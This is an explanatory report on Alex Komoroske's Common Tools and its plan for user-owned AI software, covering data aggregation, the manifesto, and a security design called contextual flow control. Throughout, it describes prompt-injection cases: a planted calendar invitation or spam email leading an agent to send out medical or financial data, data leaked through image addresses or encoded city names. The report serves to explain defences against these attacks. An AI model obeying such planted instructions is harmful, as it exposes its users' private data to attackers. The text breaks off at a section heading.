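# Common Tools: Alex Komoroske's plan for a user-owned, open ecosystem of AI agents and software

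## What is Common Tools trying to build?

Common Tools is a software company led by Alex Komoroske, who previously managed products at Google and ran corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe. It aims to let people run AI and small programs, including ones written by strangers, on their private data without handing that data to a large platform.

Suppose a family has one child with coeliac disease and another with a nut allergy. The children's meals are listed across a school calendar, a football club's calendar and both parents' calendars. The family wants a tool that looks a week ahead, finds the meals that someone else will provide, and flags those the parents should discuss with the organiser. Few companies would find it worthwhile to sell such a tool. But a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can answer questions and write software, could create it on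 request, or another parent may already have one to share. An agent, meaning an LLM that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, could also write to the organiser for the family.

All of this depends on context, the information about a person and a task that an AI system can use when it acts. Here the context includes children's medical details. The family could take the easy course and leave it with an aggregator, a company that gathers many users and their data in one service and gains power from holding both. Or they could trust the stranger who wrote the tool. Even if the stranger is honest, the tool is at risk of prompt injection, in which text planted in material an LLM reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a calendar invitation could contain an instruction to send the family's records to an outside address. Common Tools wants to build a system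 in which the family can use the tool anyway and no company sees the data.

### The founders and the company

Komoroske spent 13 years at Google and left as a director of product management, according to Every's *He's Building AI for the Person You Want to Become*, a July 2025 article that accompanied a podcast interview with him. The job most relevant to his present work was lead product manager for Chrome's web platform team, which works on what websites can do inside a browser. The team cannot decide much alone, because rival browser makers have to support the same web. In Every's *Transcript* of the interview, Komoroske told Dan Shipper that product managers at Google can get "a little bit of a God complex" when 50 million people use a feature the day after its release, but that working on the web cured him of any such illusion. He was already interested in systems that nobody controls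 as an undergraduate, when he wrote his thesis on how power works among Wikipedia's volunteers.

Komoroske's co-founder is Bernhard Seefeld, according to the podcaster Michael Garfield in *AI Doesn't Have To Be This Way feat. Alex Komoroske*. The company seems to have been planning its hiring by about the start of 2025, based on Komoroske's story about asking a chatbot for advice on a signing bonus. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose that its directors must weigh against shareholders' returns. Komoroske mentioned this when Shipper asked whether the kind of technology he wants is compatible with the ordinary startup. He thinks it is, and he considers who pays for the service more important than the charter.

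### Software for one person

Komoroske concedes that the product is hard to describe and that listeners sometimes suspect him of being coy. He calls it a "fabric", a shared layer that holds a user's data, runs software on it and enforces the data's rules. He also calls it "coactive", meaning that the person and the AI both work on the same material, each adding details or small pieces of software. He contrasts this with a chatbot, where the two take turns adding messages to an ever longer thread. He told Every that chat is a good way to begin a task, because the user can say anything, but a poor way to keep one going for months. He described himself as lost among dozens of his own conversations.

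The fabric is meant to hold software that fits one person. A program that is expensive to write needs a market large enough to repay the cost. When LLMs make programs almost free to write, someone can make one "for a niche of a single user", as Komoroske (2026) puts it in *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26*, part of the running notes he publishes every week. He lists four reasons why useful software goes unbuilt at present, all of which apply to the dietary tool. The software may earn too little, depend too much on one person's circumstances, expose its maker to liability without bringing in revenue, or require more trust than people will give a stranger.

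Making code easier to write removes only some of those obstacles. Komoroske writes that maintaining software is harder than writing it, and that a program that looks 80 percent finished is about 20 percent of the way to something people can depend on. A dietary checker that misses one birthday party in ten may be worse than none, because the parents will have stopped checking for themselves. He also doubts that most people will think of their problems as software problems, however easy writing software becomes. Sharing between strangers is therefore important to the plan, because if only a minority ever make tools, everyone else needs a safe way to use those tools. Komoroske considers it "fundamentally dangerous" today to run a stranger's skill (a package of instructions and scripts for an agent).

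He also wants the pieces to combine. In the February 2026 notes, a person connects their fabric to the services that already hold their data. The fabric pulls in the data, lets software and LLMs act on it, and writes the results back to those services. Any program in the fabric can work on any of the data, as long as the data goes only where it is supposed to. People can then join their fabrics to those of friends or colleagues, and Komoroske imagines these links eventually forming a planet-sized "common fabric". He phrases much of this as a wish ("I want a secure fabric"), and it is best read as one.

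### Intentional technology and the super-assistant

The product reflects a broader idea that Komoroske calls intentional technology. He wants software to serve what people "want to want", such as time with their families or articles that challenge their opinions, whereas software that maximises engagement gives them what they want in the moment. In the Every interview he said intentional technology has four features. It is human-centred, by which he means organised around the individual's intentions and not a corporation's. It is private by design, so only the user can see, move or share the data. It is prosocial, helping people live among others instead of turning each into what he called a "little island". It is also open-ended, so users can build new things inside it without first persuading a product manager to prioritise their request.

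Some of these features are easier to check than others. An outsider can inspect a system to find out who can read the data or whether users can add their own software. The claim that a product serves someone's deeper intentions is much vaguer, and a company that sells advertising could make the same claim about its own assistant.

Komoroske is clearer about what he opposes. In June 2025 he published *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* in Techdirt, in reply to an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Citing reports of internal communications, he wrote that OpenAI meant to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant", the main way people would use AI. Such an assistant would keep memories of its users that they could not fully audit. "A dossier is not for you; it is about you," he wrote. In the slides of a September 2025 talk with almost the same title, he calls an assistant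 with divided loyalties "a double agent".

Even if the company behind an assistant had the best intentions, Komoroske would still object that a single memory mixes things people keep apart. When ChatGPT gained its memory feature, he asked it what it knew about him, and the answer included the starting salary at his company, which came from a conversation six months earlier. He asks listeners to imagine confiding in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and then having it bring up those confidences while they are showing something to their boss. Shipper replied that friends also carry our secrets from one setting to another and know when to keep quiet, and that ChatGPT could to some extent do the same. He also suggested replacing the one "mega brain" with several AIs, each with its own context about the user, which could meet in a group chat. Komoroske agreed and imagined a therapist bot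 and a boss bot talking to each other, where the therapist bot might reasonably decide to stay quiet. So even with separate memories, a bot in a shared conversation would still have to judge what to repeat.

Komoroske does not object to large AI companies as such. He told Every that in Altman's position he would do what Altman is doing, and he compared ChatGPT to AOL, the service that brought many Americans online before the open web outgrew it. He accepts that a few companies may end up training all the leading models because training is expensive. He sees little harm in that if the models keep no record of their users and users can switch between them. He worries about one company owning both the model and the store of everybody's context.

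### What "user-owned" means

"User-owned" means that users own their data and the computing they pay for, not that they hold shares in Common Tools. Komoroske's standard for data ownership requires more than the download button that many services already offer. In the Techdirt essay, owning data means that nobody else can see it, no algorithm analyses it without permission, and a person can change services without losing their history.

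Komoroske would store data in the cloud, encrypted with the user's own keys, and rely on confidential computing (hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read) to keep the cloud company out. He likes the "local-first" movement, which builds software that keeps the main copy of the data on the user's own devices, but he finds the approach impractical for most people because devices fall out of sync and a phone cannot reach a laptop that is switched off.

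Komoroske also argues that a company which gives computing away must have some other reason for supplying it, and that this reason will shape the product. His January 2025 note, *The last era of software was based around zero marginal costs*, described how consumer companies made money when serving one more user cost almost nothing. They could sell expensive hardware, exclusive media, or advertising. Most came to rely on advertising, which pays only with a very large audience and so favours very large companies. If users pay for their own computing, by subscription or by usage, the provider can support itself without selling their attention.

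Komoroske calls payment necessary but not sufficient. His example is OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT subscriptions but, in his view, is still following the engagement playbook. A subscription business has an incentive to make leaving painful, and one that charges by usage earns more when people use more. Privacy is therefore also needed, because a provider that cannot read users' data cannot compile a dossier from it, whatever its incentives. Shipper suggested that users might also refuse to be manipulated. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering, they revolted, as they never had over Facebook's feed. Komoroske allowed that this might work in egregious cases, but admitted that he enjoys hearing from a chatbot how astute his observations are, although he does not "want to want that".

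The obvious objection is that many people will not pay. They have had free email, maps and search for decades, and some could not afford another subscription. Komoroske comes closest to answering this when he discusses why people would use the software at all. Shipper told him that most cryptocurrency users had ended up on Coinbase, a conventional company, despite the ideals of the people who built the technology. Komoroske agreed that a product for people who care most about privacy would stay small, and gave the social network Mastodon as an example. He expects his first users to be tinkerers who come because the software can do things that other software cannot. The privacy protections are there to keep it from being "creepy", and most users would never need to understand how they work.

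Some evidence supports the first half of that. Early in 2026 enthusiasts rushed to connect their files and accounts to OpenClaw, an agent that Komoroske called "absurdly, catastrophically insecure". He took the rush as a sign of huge pent-up demand for AI that can work across all of a person's data. But those people took the new abilities without the protection, which is awkward for him. If a large company offers much the same abilities for free, Common Tools would have to persuade people to pay for protection they have so far been willing to do without. Komoroske's reply does not address that case.

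### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

During 2025 Komoroske also organised a group of technologists and writers to set down principles for the industry as a whole. Komoroske (2025) sent a draft of *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* to his mailing list on 22 October, and the group launched it in early December at an event held by the magazine *WIRED* in San Francisco. The final text, by Appleton, Arbesman, Barcay and colleagues (2025), has fifteen drafters. Both founders of Common Tools are among them, as are Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, the internet scholar Clay Shirky and the programmer Simon Willison. "Resonance" is their term for the feeling that something speaks to one's deeper values, and they borrow the thought from the architect Christopher Alexander, who studied why some buildings make people feel at home and others deaden them. They propose five principles:

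- Private: people are the primary stewards of their own context and determine how it is used.
- Dedicated: software works exclusively for its user, with no hidden agenda, and uses data in ways the user would expect.
- Plural: no single entity controls the digital spaces people inhabit.
- Adaptable: software is open-ended enough to meet each person's particular needs.
- Prosocial: technology helps people to connect, to coordinate and to look after shared spaces.

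Four of these principles closely match the features of intentional technology from the July interview, and "plural" is new. The October draft of the privacy principle required that users "stay in full control of their data and context". The final version acknowledges that data "often involves multiple stakeholders" and calls only for primary stewardship. Full control would be too much to ask in the family's case, because a birthday party entry in their calendars is also information about the child whose birthday it is, and both parents may have a claim to the allergy list.

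The manifesto does not mention Common Tools or contain a product design. Its signatories commit to building, funding and championing products that follow its principles, which companies with quite different plans could also do. Early signatories such as the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed those principles, which is not evidence that Komoroske's system works. In Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*, Masnick presented the manifesto as a starting point and hoped it would help people inside technology companies push back against their employers.

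The blogger wesleyac (2025), in *The "Resonant Computing Manifesto" is not very good*, criticized the manifesto as the latest name for a utopia that much the same people had been promising for years. Several of Techdirt's readers liked the principles but found no plan for achieving them, and one pointed out that the free software movement had been pursuing something similar for forty years. Masnick answered that everyone involved knew that movement well. Another reader would not support the manifesto without seeing the mechanisms that would stop a company from treating its users well at first and exploiting them later. The drafters had left questions of implementation to a separate list of theses, which they invited outsiders to help write.

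## Why does data gather in a few companies, and could an open ecosystem reverse that?

Komoroske traces the concentration of personal data to the same-origin policy, a security rule in web browsers. The policy stops code from one web address from reading another's data, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the email open in the next. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding The Web Security Model, Part III* defines an address's origin as its scheme (such as https), host (such as example.com) and port, a number that distinguishes services on the same machine. Two pages can read each other's data only if all three match. A page can display a picture from another site, but its code cannot read the pixels.

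The rule makes it safe to follow a link to an unfamiliar site, because the site has no information about its visitors until they provide some. Komoroske approves of this but objects to what happens once they do. *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet* (Komoroske, 2025) uses the wider term "same origin paradigm" for any software, including phone apps, in which each site or app holds its own data and people must trust or refuse it as a whole. Someone who lets an app see their photos to tidy them up has, in effect, trusted whoever runs that app to do anything with the photos, now and in future, including sending them elsewhere.

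### The iron triangle

Komoroske says designers settle for this blunt arrangement because of a constraint he calls the iron triangle. A system can safely allow any two of sensitive data, network access, and untrusted code (software from developers the user does not know), but not all three. Untrusted code with access to both the data and the network can read a bank login and send it to a thief.

In the Every interview, Komoroske sorted existing systems by what they give up. The web runs anyone's code and connects it to the network, but keeps sensitive data out of reach. Phones allow sensitive data and network access, but the code has to come through an app store, whose owner reviews it and takes a cut of sales. The remaining combination would let a stranger's program use sensitive data without network access, so it could sort private photos safely but could not fetch a map or share an album.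 When Dan Shipper pointed out that Windows had thrived for years without an app store, Komoroske replied that this was why installing software on it was more dangerous. So the triangle limits what a system can do safely, and people have often accepted the danger.

The family's dietary tool needs all three corners because it runs a stranger's code, reads children's medical details, and fetches calendars over the network.

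### The aggregation ratchet

Data kept in separate places creates work for anyone who needs it together. Komoroske gives the example of a trip, with flights in an email account, the hotel booking in another app, restaurant recommendations in a Google document and dates in a calendar. The traveller can copy everything by hand or give one service, such as Google, access to all of it. After that, the easiest way to share the plans with fellow travellers is through the service that already has them.

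Each such choice makes the next one more likely. The service with the most data can do the most for its users, so it attracts more of them and receives more data, a cycle called the aggregation ratchet. A startup with a clever scheduling feature has to persuade people to share their calendars, while Google Calendar can offer a similar feature to people whose appointments it already holds. This can happen without anyone planning it, and Komoroske does not accuse anyone of doing so.

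He thinks people then get less from their data than they could. Once leaving a service is hard, its owner has little reason to fix any annoyance smaller than the trouble of leaving. *Bits and Bobs 1/19/26* (Komoroske, 2026) calls this the "switch cost floor". Large companies also ignore small markets. Komoroske told Every that a feature with 50,000 likely users would have been too small to interest a team at Google.

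Komoroske (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim in *Bits and Bobs 4/27/26*, writing that the value of context "goes up with the square of the amount of data". By this formula, a person's ten units of data are worth 10 × 10 = 100 in one place, but only 5 × (2 × 2) = 20 if split evenly among five services. New data is also worth more to a service that already holds more. A tenth unit raises the value of a service's data from 81 to 100, a gain of 19, while the same unit adds only 1 for a newcomer with no data.

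Komoroske offers no measurements for this. It is reasonable to guess that value grows with the square of the amount of data if the value comes from connecting pairs of facts. Ten facts kept together make 45 pairs, while the same facts split into five groups of two make only five. But most pairs are useless. For example, knowing about a dentist's appointment doesn't help with a pasta recipe, and ten years of old calendar entries may hardly improve next week's plans.

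Three months earlier, in the January notes, he had proposed a different formula, in which value grows as "n^m" and another item from a source already in use is worth far less than the first item from a new one. He does not define the letters, but one natural reading is n items from each of m sources. Ten emails and ten appointments make 100 possible pairs, and adding ten bank payments makes 1,000 possible triples. Doubling the emails instead would give only 200 pairs. This matters for Common Tools because the largest holder of data has a lead that is very hard to close if value depends on quantity, whereas a newcomer that connects to many sources might do more for a person than a large company with years of email and little else if variety counts.

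### What AI changes

Komoroske expects AI to speed up the ratchet because assistants depend heavily on context. An assistant that sees a person's email, calendar and documents together might help plan their day, while one that sees only fragments gives generic advice. Cheap software does not solve this if it arrives through today's app stores, because each new app is another place for data to get stuck. He borrows researcher Geoffrey Litt's comparison to bringing "a talented sous chef to a food court".

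Companies also have a commercial reason to gather data. Komoroske (2025) writes in *Bits and Bobs 11/24/25* that a company gains leverage over its users by storing their important data and controlling what appears on their screens. A company that only provides a model for other programs to call does neither. He thinks this is why OpenAI has pushed so hard to build a consumer product with a memory.

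Komoroske also finds hope in the same facts. Because developers can rent a capable model that remembers nothing, they can build competing products on top of it and switch suppliers later. He compares model companies to electricity providers, whose customers rarely care where the current comes from. He is relieved that OpenAI sold access to its models before it released ChatGPT, because rivals then had to sell access too, and the practice would now be hard to stop. He also guesses that most of the world's code just moves data from one format to another, and LLMs will now write that code cheaply for anyone who asks. The resulting abundance of programs, which he calls "infinite software", could connect services whose owners never found it worthwhile to connect them.

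Komoroske compares ChatGPT to AOL because he thinks closed products tend to lead at the start of a new technology, when one company can make everything fit together. Later, in his view, there are more possible uses than any one company can build, and an open system overtakes the closed one if it has some way to get started. He told Shipper that this might be just "a hopeful thing", and that closed systems had been ahead for about ten years.

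Komoroske has since changed the comparison. In *Bits and Bobs 5/26/26*, Komoroske (2026) wrote about OpenClaw and a rival agent called Hermes, and concluded that "We're still in the Mosaic era, awaiting the AOL." Mosaic was the browser that made the web popular in 1993. Both remarks can be true, since the 2025 one was about chatbots and this one was about agents. But if the AOL of agents has yet to arrive, a polished and possibly closed mass-market product comes next, and the open phase is further off than the earlier comparison implied.

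Komoroske's own theory also gives a reason to doubt the parallel with AOL. People who left AOL gave up an email address and some chat rooms. If context is as valuable as he believes, people who leave an assistant after several years will give up much more, so an open rival will have a harder time attracting them.

### The case for an open ecosystem, and its costs

Komoroske argues that an open ecosystem has an advantage that a company cannot copy, which is that newcomers don't have to depend on an owner. As a company's platform grows, joining it becomes more useful but also more worrying, because newcomers will depend on an increasingly powerful owner. An open ecosystem also becomes more useful as it grows, but without that worry, so it can grow faster than a closed network with the same features.

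His example of success is Home Assistant, open software for controlling the devices in a house. Its enthusiasts have built far more than any one company would pay for. One person who wants a feature badly enough can add it, and everyone else with a similar problem then benefits. Home Assistant suits this approach unusually well, though, because it is useful to one household even if no other household uses it.

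Komoroske writes that "there's never a good time to decentralize", just as there is never a good time to plant a tree, because the effort comes now and most of the benefit comes much later. Coordination is also hard. He suggests that the pressure to centralise depends on how many parties there are and how hard it is for any two of them to agree. A hundred companies would need 4,950 agreements to deal with each other directly, but only a hundred to deal through one hub. No hub is necessary where agreement is trivial. For example, a browser can check a website's security certificate without any prior arrangement with that website.

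Open ecosystems often still develop a central hub. Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, allows many decentralised arrangements, yet most people use it through GitHub, a single company's service. Komoroske does not mind, because GitHub is optional and programmers could go around it if it became greedy. He calls such services "optional catalytic complements". His defence depends on programmers realistically being able to leave, and he himself says that people are very reluctant to leave a service when they benefit from everyone else being there.

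Komoroske worries most about capture, which is a risk when one organisation controls most of the investment in an open ecosystem. If several powerful organisations invest, their competing interests keep any one of them from taking control. By that reasoning, a fabric that Common Tools builds almost alone will be most exposed to capture in its early years, until others with similar influence invest too.

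He also gives an example of why a better security design may not win users. In the early days of online shopping, people told researchers they were afraid to type their card numbers into websites, so an industry coalition designed a thorough solution called Secure Electronic Transactions. But once Amazon offered almost any book they wanted, people typed in their card numbers anyway.

### How much does the browser rule explain?

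The essay blames "every frustration with modern technology" on the rule, which it describes as a quick fix that Netscape's engineers made one night in the 1990s. That simplifies the history. Educated Guesswork describes a large set of rules that evolved gradually, and Komoroske gave Shipper a similar account, in which cookies, scripts and local storage each extended the boundary in turn.

More importantly, the rule limits what code can read inside a browser, but it does not stop two companies' servers from exchanging data. For example, someone who visits the website of Pottery Barn, a furniture shop, will later see its advertisements on other sites. Komoroske (2025) himself points out in *Bits and Bobs 9/2/25* that the shop does not know which sites they visited, but an advertising company they have never heard of does. Many sites load material from the same advertising company, and browsers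 have traditionally sent that company its own cookie each time, which lets it recognise the same browser on every site. Companies have exchanged data for decades when it was profitable. If a person's hotel booking does not reach their calendar, the cause may be that neither company gains much by sending it.

Readers raised further objections under Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech’s Data Monopolies*, which endorsed the essay. Mark Murphy, who has written books on Android development, pointed out that the browser's rule doesn't apply to phone apps, which have ways to communicate with each other. An anonymous reader traced Android's separation of apps to Unix, an older operating system that separated the users of a shared computer. Android treats each app as a separate user. The reader also noted that Windows programs could open each other's files but often couldn't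 interpret them.

Desktop computing is a useful test of whether separating data is the main cause of concentration, because Komoroske himself offers the file system as an alternative to the same origin paradigm. Microsoft came to dominate both operating systems and office software without that separation, though Komoroske could fairly reply that this was a different kind of power. People's files did stay on their own disks, and in the January notes he says that in the desktop era the software was valuable and the data was not.

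Several other forces can produce the same result. Stratechery's *Commoditizing Suppliers* attributes aggregators' power to owning demand. Once a company has the customers, suppliers must come to it and become interchangeable. Komoroske used to say much the same. In January 2024, Bits and Bobs' *Platforms and aggregators both enable new kinds of experiences in their ecosystem* described aggregators as resting on "cornered consumer demand", with no mention of browser security. The software developer Dion Almaer recalled that many people in Silicon Valley had told him they wanted to build a modern version of Craigslist, the classified advertising site. None had succeeded, because Craigslist's value was in its buyers and sellers. Its advertisements are public, so moving private data was not the obstacle. Default settings also matter. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had unlawfully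 maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default.

The essay's ratchet combines two effects. A service can become more useful to a person because it holds more of that person's data, as in the trip example, or because other people use it. Komoroske illustrates the second effect in the May 2026 notes, where he says that WhatsApp and Google Docs are the only workable tools for collaborating because enough people have accounts. Making private data safe to move would weaken the first effect but do little about the second. Common Tools therefore has a much better chance in personal planning, research and household administration than in messaging, marketplaces and social networks.

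### The web, portability law, Solid and the AT Protocol

The AOL comparison usually stops when the open web wins. *Imagining, Studying and Realising A Less Harmful App Ecosystem* (2022) follows the web past that point, from its open and equal footing in 1989 to its domination by a few gatekeeper companies thirty years later. Anyone could still publish a website without permission, but the open technology did not prevent concentration in the services built on it.

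European law has tried to address the problem by making data portable. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to receive their data in a machine-readable form. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to give users, and other services they authorise, continuous access to their data. It also requires large messaging services to connect with rivals that ask, and in late 2025 WhatsApp began to do so in Europe with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. These are gains, but they have not noticeably loosened the largest companies' hold. One reason is that a one-off export goes out of date as soon as the user adds something new, such as an appointment. Another is that the new service receives a full copy of the data, so the user must trust it as much as the old one.

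The digital-rights group EFF would go further and require large companies to let third-party software operate their services on a user's behalf. It accepts that this could give those companies fewer ways to block software that abuses people's privacy, and proposes to address that risk separately.

Solid, a project led by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, lets people keep their data in a personal store and decide which apps may read it. It has produced working software and public-sector projects, notably in Flanders, but no widely used app. Solid separates data from apps, which is half of what Komoroske wants. But an app with permission to read a store can still copy the data, so Solid alone does not break the iron triangle.

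The AT Protocol, the open standard beneath the social network Bluesky, has attracted far more people, and Bluesky had passed 40 million accounts by the end of 2025. Users can move their account to another provider and keep their followers, and a tool called Bounce can transfer followers to Mastodon, which runs on a different standard. In February 2026 Komoroske called the protocol the "current leading candidate" for a medium on which software that respects its users could grow. Yet most accounts sit on servers run by Bluesky's own company, which is close to the situation he warns about, in which one organisation makes most of the investment. Some of the groups around the protocol are also financially fragile. Cosmik, which works on shared tools for researchers, credited its progress in 2025 to grants and was still looking for a way to support itself. And because the protocol was designed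 for public posts, it has not had to solve how to let strangers' code work on private data.

### Connectors

In July 2025 Komoroske predicted that people would put all their data in one place for AI to use. Assistants have since become able to reach data where it is already stored. They do this through connectors, which let an assistant query an outside service, for example to read a calendar or search a company's files. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Metavert's *Open Platform vs Walled Garden* puts downloads of the protocol's developer kits at 97 million a month by early 2026. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the figure shows interest among developers but is weak evidence of use by ordinary people. Komoroske reported in January 2026 that few people were installing the apps inside ChatGPT, though he gave no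 figures.

The prediction looks too simple if taken literally, because an assistant can combine a flight, a hotel and a calendar while three different companies keep storing the data. But power may shift to the assistant. In his May 2026 notes, Komoroske describes services turning into "dumb pipes" for agents. A service that people no longer look at is easy to replace, and he admits he does not know what else the companies that run these services could do.

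Gordon Brander argued in Squishy Computer's *Aggregators aren't open-ended* (2021) that products normally become components of later products, but that aggregators had avoided this. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubted the premise at the time. Connectors give his doubt some support, since an agent can now treat a giant service as one component among many.

Whether open connectors help users depends on who owns the assistant that uses them. The data writer Benn Stancil observes in *Producer theory* that companies which already gather data are recasting themselves as "context layers for AI", and that large ones can buy connectors and a search engine. If the assistant keeps a memory of everything it has fetched, it becomes the new aggregator. If people can take that memory elsewhere, an open standard for connectors makes it easier to change assistants, because the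 new one can plug into the same services. Connectors don't solve the trust problem, because a permission can restrict an assistant to reading one calendar but does not control where the assistant sends the appointments afterwards.

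## How could software written by strangers use private data safely?

If an assistant can read a person's appointments, something has to control where it sends them. OpenClaw, an agent that enthusiasts rushed to connect to their files and accounts, showed the danger of lacking that control. Komoroske wrote in February 2026 that no company would have built anything so reckless. He said companies had kept "insulation on the wires" to protect people, who were now chewing through it to reach the power. He thinks OpenClaw points towards the future but isn't the future itself, because it lacks a layer that can hold the data safely.

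### Why a sandbox is not enough

Some people ran OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. This is a form of sandboxing, which keeps a program from damaging anything outside its confines. An agent that deletes every file it can find will delete only those in the virtual machine. But Komoroske points out that people then put all their sensitive data inside too. If the family with the two allergies does this and gives the agent their email account, a planted calendar invitation can trick the agent into emailing out the children's medical details without leaving the virtual machine.

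Cutting off the network would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't write to the party's organiser. In April, Komoroske wrote that such agents work most reliably in relative isolation, which "defeats the whole point" of having them. He still considers sandboxes necessary. He thinks coding agents caught on first partly because programmers already had other protections. Programmers can recover lost work with version control, and they are careful about what they let into a codebase. Most people have no similar protections for their email and bank records.

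Komoroske also doubts that developers can filter out prompt injection. He told Every that it resembles SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name. SQL has a strict grammar, so programmers can reliably mark such input as plain text. LLMs have no equivalent, because any sentence in their input might work as an instruction. Even loading an image can leak data if the agent puts a secret in the web address it requests.

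A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but Komoroske said that even 99.999 percent reliability would be too low for an agent that can make a $5,000 purchase. That standard seems too strict for ordinary mistakes, since people already delegate purchases to human assistants who make more of them. It is more reasonable for attacks, because if one planted email in 100,000 succeeds, an attacker who sends a million can expect about ten successes.

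Komoroske's iron triangle resembles the "lethal trifecta" described by the programmer Simon Willison. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison defines the trifecta as private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With this combination, hostile text alone can do the damage that Komoroske attributes to untrusted code. Willison thinks the only solution is to remove one of the three, whereas Komoroske wants to keep them all and control how data moves between them.

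### Contextual flow control

Komoroske calls his approach contextual flow control, a name he introduced in Bits and Bobs' *New laws of physics for software* (2024). It uses information flow control, a family of computer security methods, to achieve contextual integrity, a form of privacy described by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

Contextual integrity means that information flows in line with the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. In the Every interview, Komoroske said that lawyers tend to ask instead whether the user consented, and engineers tend to ask whether the data is encrypted. A company can get consent and encrypt the data but still use it in ways that would shock the person the data describes.

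Komoroske summarizes contextual integrity as "My data is used in line with my interest and intent". This is narrower than Nissenbaum's idea, in which the norms depend on the setting and can protect other people. If a parent wants to give a catering company the allergy list for a whole school class, the parent's intent doesn't determine whether sharing it is appropriate. A system that enforces only its owner's wishes would therefore fall short of contextual integrity whenever the data is about someone else.

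Information flow control, a technique about fifty years old, tracks data even after a program has read it, which a connector's permission doesn't do. It attaches labels to the data and copies them to anything the program derives from it. Komoroske would divide software into modules that can exchange data only through channels the system monitors. The system can then treat any output as if it may contain anything the module has read, so it doesn't need to analyze a stranger's code.

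He compares this to "type checking for privacy policies". Before a program runs, a type checker looks for certain mistakes, such as multiplying a name by a number. Contextual flow control would similarly reject a program that connects a private calendar to an advertiser. An LLM could read the error and rewrite the program until it passed. Komoroske made a similar point in April 2026 about the programming language Rust. However many workarounds an LLM tries, Rust's compiler will reject a program with a data race, in which two parts of the program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it.

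A program can pass a privacy check and still expose private data if the policy behind the check allows it, just as a Rust program without data races can still calculate someone's taxes wrongly. Komoroske told Every in July 2025 that contextual flow control was "still very fuzzy".

### The rule, and two examples

He gave no formula when he introduced the idea, but the usual rule in information flow control is short. Let R(x) be the set of restrictions on a piece of data x, and T(x) its trust level, with 0 for material from strangers and 1 for material from the user. When a module produces an output y from inputs x₁ to xₙ:

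R(y) = R(x₁) ∪ … ∪ R(xₙ)

T(y) = min(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ))

So the output takes on every restriction of its inputs and the lowest trust level among them. Each channel c, such as an email account or a connection to another company, has a set A(c) of restrictions it can honour and a minimum trust level M(c). The output may leave through c only if:

R(y) ⊆ A(c) and T(y) ≥ M(c)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the same approach for AI agents. Researchers applied it to calendars before LLMs existed. In *Laminar*, Alice and Bob want to find a time to meet while keeping their calendars mostly secret. Each puts a secrecy label on their calendar. A program must take on both labels to read both calendars, and then it can't freely send out information from them.

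Suppose a stranger has written a travel planner. It reads the user's calendar, which carries the restriction "owner only", finds a trip to Lisbon and prepares a request to a weather service. The request inherits the restriction. The weather service can't honour it, so the system blocks the request, although "Lisbon" looks harmless. The user, or someone they trust, has to add a rule that releases the city name to the weather service. When the forecast comes back, the planner can combine it with the calendar and show the user the result, because the user is allowed to see both.

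If the release rule lets the planner send any city name, a hostile planner can use city names as a code. With a list of 1,024 cities, each request can carry ten bits, so four requests are enough to leak a ten-digit phone number. It is safer to have a small trusted module copy the city from the trip the user selected, so that the stranger's code can't choose which city is sent. In Bits and Bobs (2024), Komoroske argues more generally that dividing software into contained modules reduces the amount of code people have to trust deeply.

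The trust level helps protect the user when an attacker plants an instruction. In Komoroske's example, a spam email contains an instruction to send the user's financial data to an outside address. Suppose the user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email. The LLM reads the user's request, which has trust level 1, and the spam, which has trust level 0. It follows the spam's instruction and tries to send a bank statement. That attempt gets the lower of the two trust levels, 0. Sending email requires level 1, so the system blocks it. The restrictions on the bank statement would also have blocked it, because the system can't enforce them at the outside address.

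Checking trust also prevents harm that involves no secret data, such as an email tricking the assistant into cancelling a child's place at the football club. Willison acknowledges that the lethal trifecta covers only data theft, not other attacks, some of them nastier. But the check also blocks legitimate work. If the user asks the assistant to answer a stranger's email, the draft depends on that email and so has trust level 0. The system can't send the draft until the user approves it or a rule makes an exception.

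### Trusting a computer in the cloud

All of this depends on the computer that enforces the rules. People who run the system at home can check that nobody has changed it, but a cloud company could quietly replace the software on its machines. Komoroske argued in *If you make a new type of software that has new laws* (Bits and Bobs, 2024) that unless people could verify a remote machine, only the few who can run software from a command line could use contextual flow control.

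In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory a program is using, so an administrator who looks at it sees only scrambled data. Remote attestation lets the user check which program is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it started and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published software. If someone has changed even one character of the program, the fingerprints will not match.

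The mathematics only shows that a particular key signed the statement, so Komoroske's July 2025 essay overstated the case in calling this "mathematical proof" of what software is running. The user also has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the key and the chip's physical protections. In 2025 researchers broke the protections of widely used processors, in some cases with equipment attached to the machine's memory. A cloud company has the physical access to its own machines that such an attack requires. Confidential computing therefore doesn't rule out spying, but an attack of this kind is still much harder than reading an ordinary database.

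Another limit of attestation is that it proves only which program is running. A program that copies every calendar to an advertiser can have a valid attestation, so someone has to read the code to find out what it does. Komoroske expects most users to ask a more knowledgeable friend, who relies on someone else, and so on down to the few security professionals who inspect the code. People already trust browser encryption in much the same way. But each update produces a new fingerprint, so the professionals have to keep checking, and a small project may struggle to keep their attention.

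The LLM also has to run in protected memory. If the system sends private text to a model on another company's ordinary servers, the text is no longer protected, and the user again has to trust that company's promises.

### When restrictions pile up

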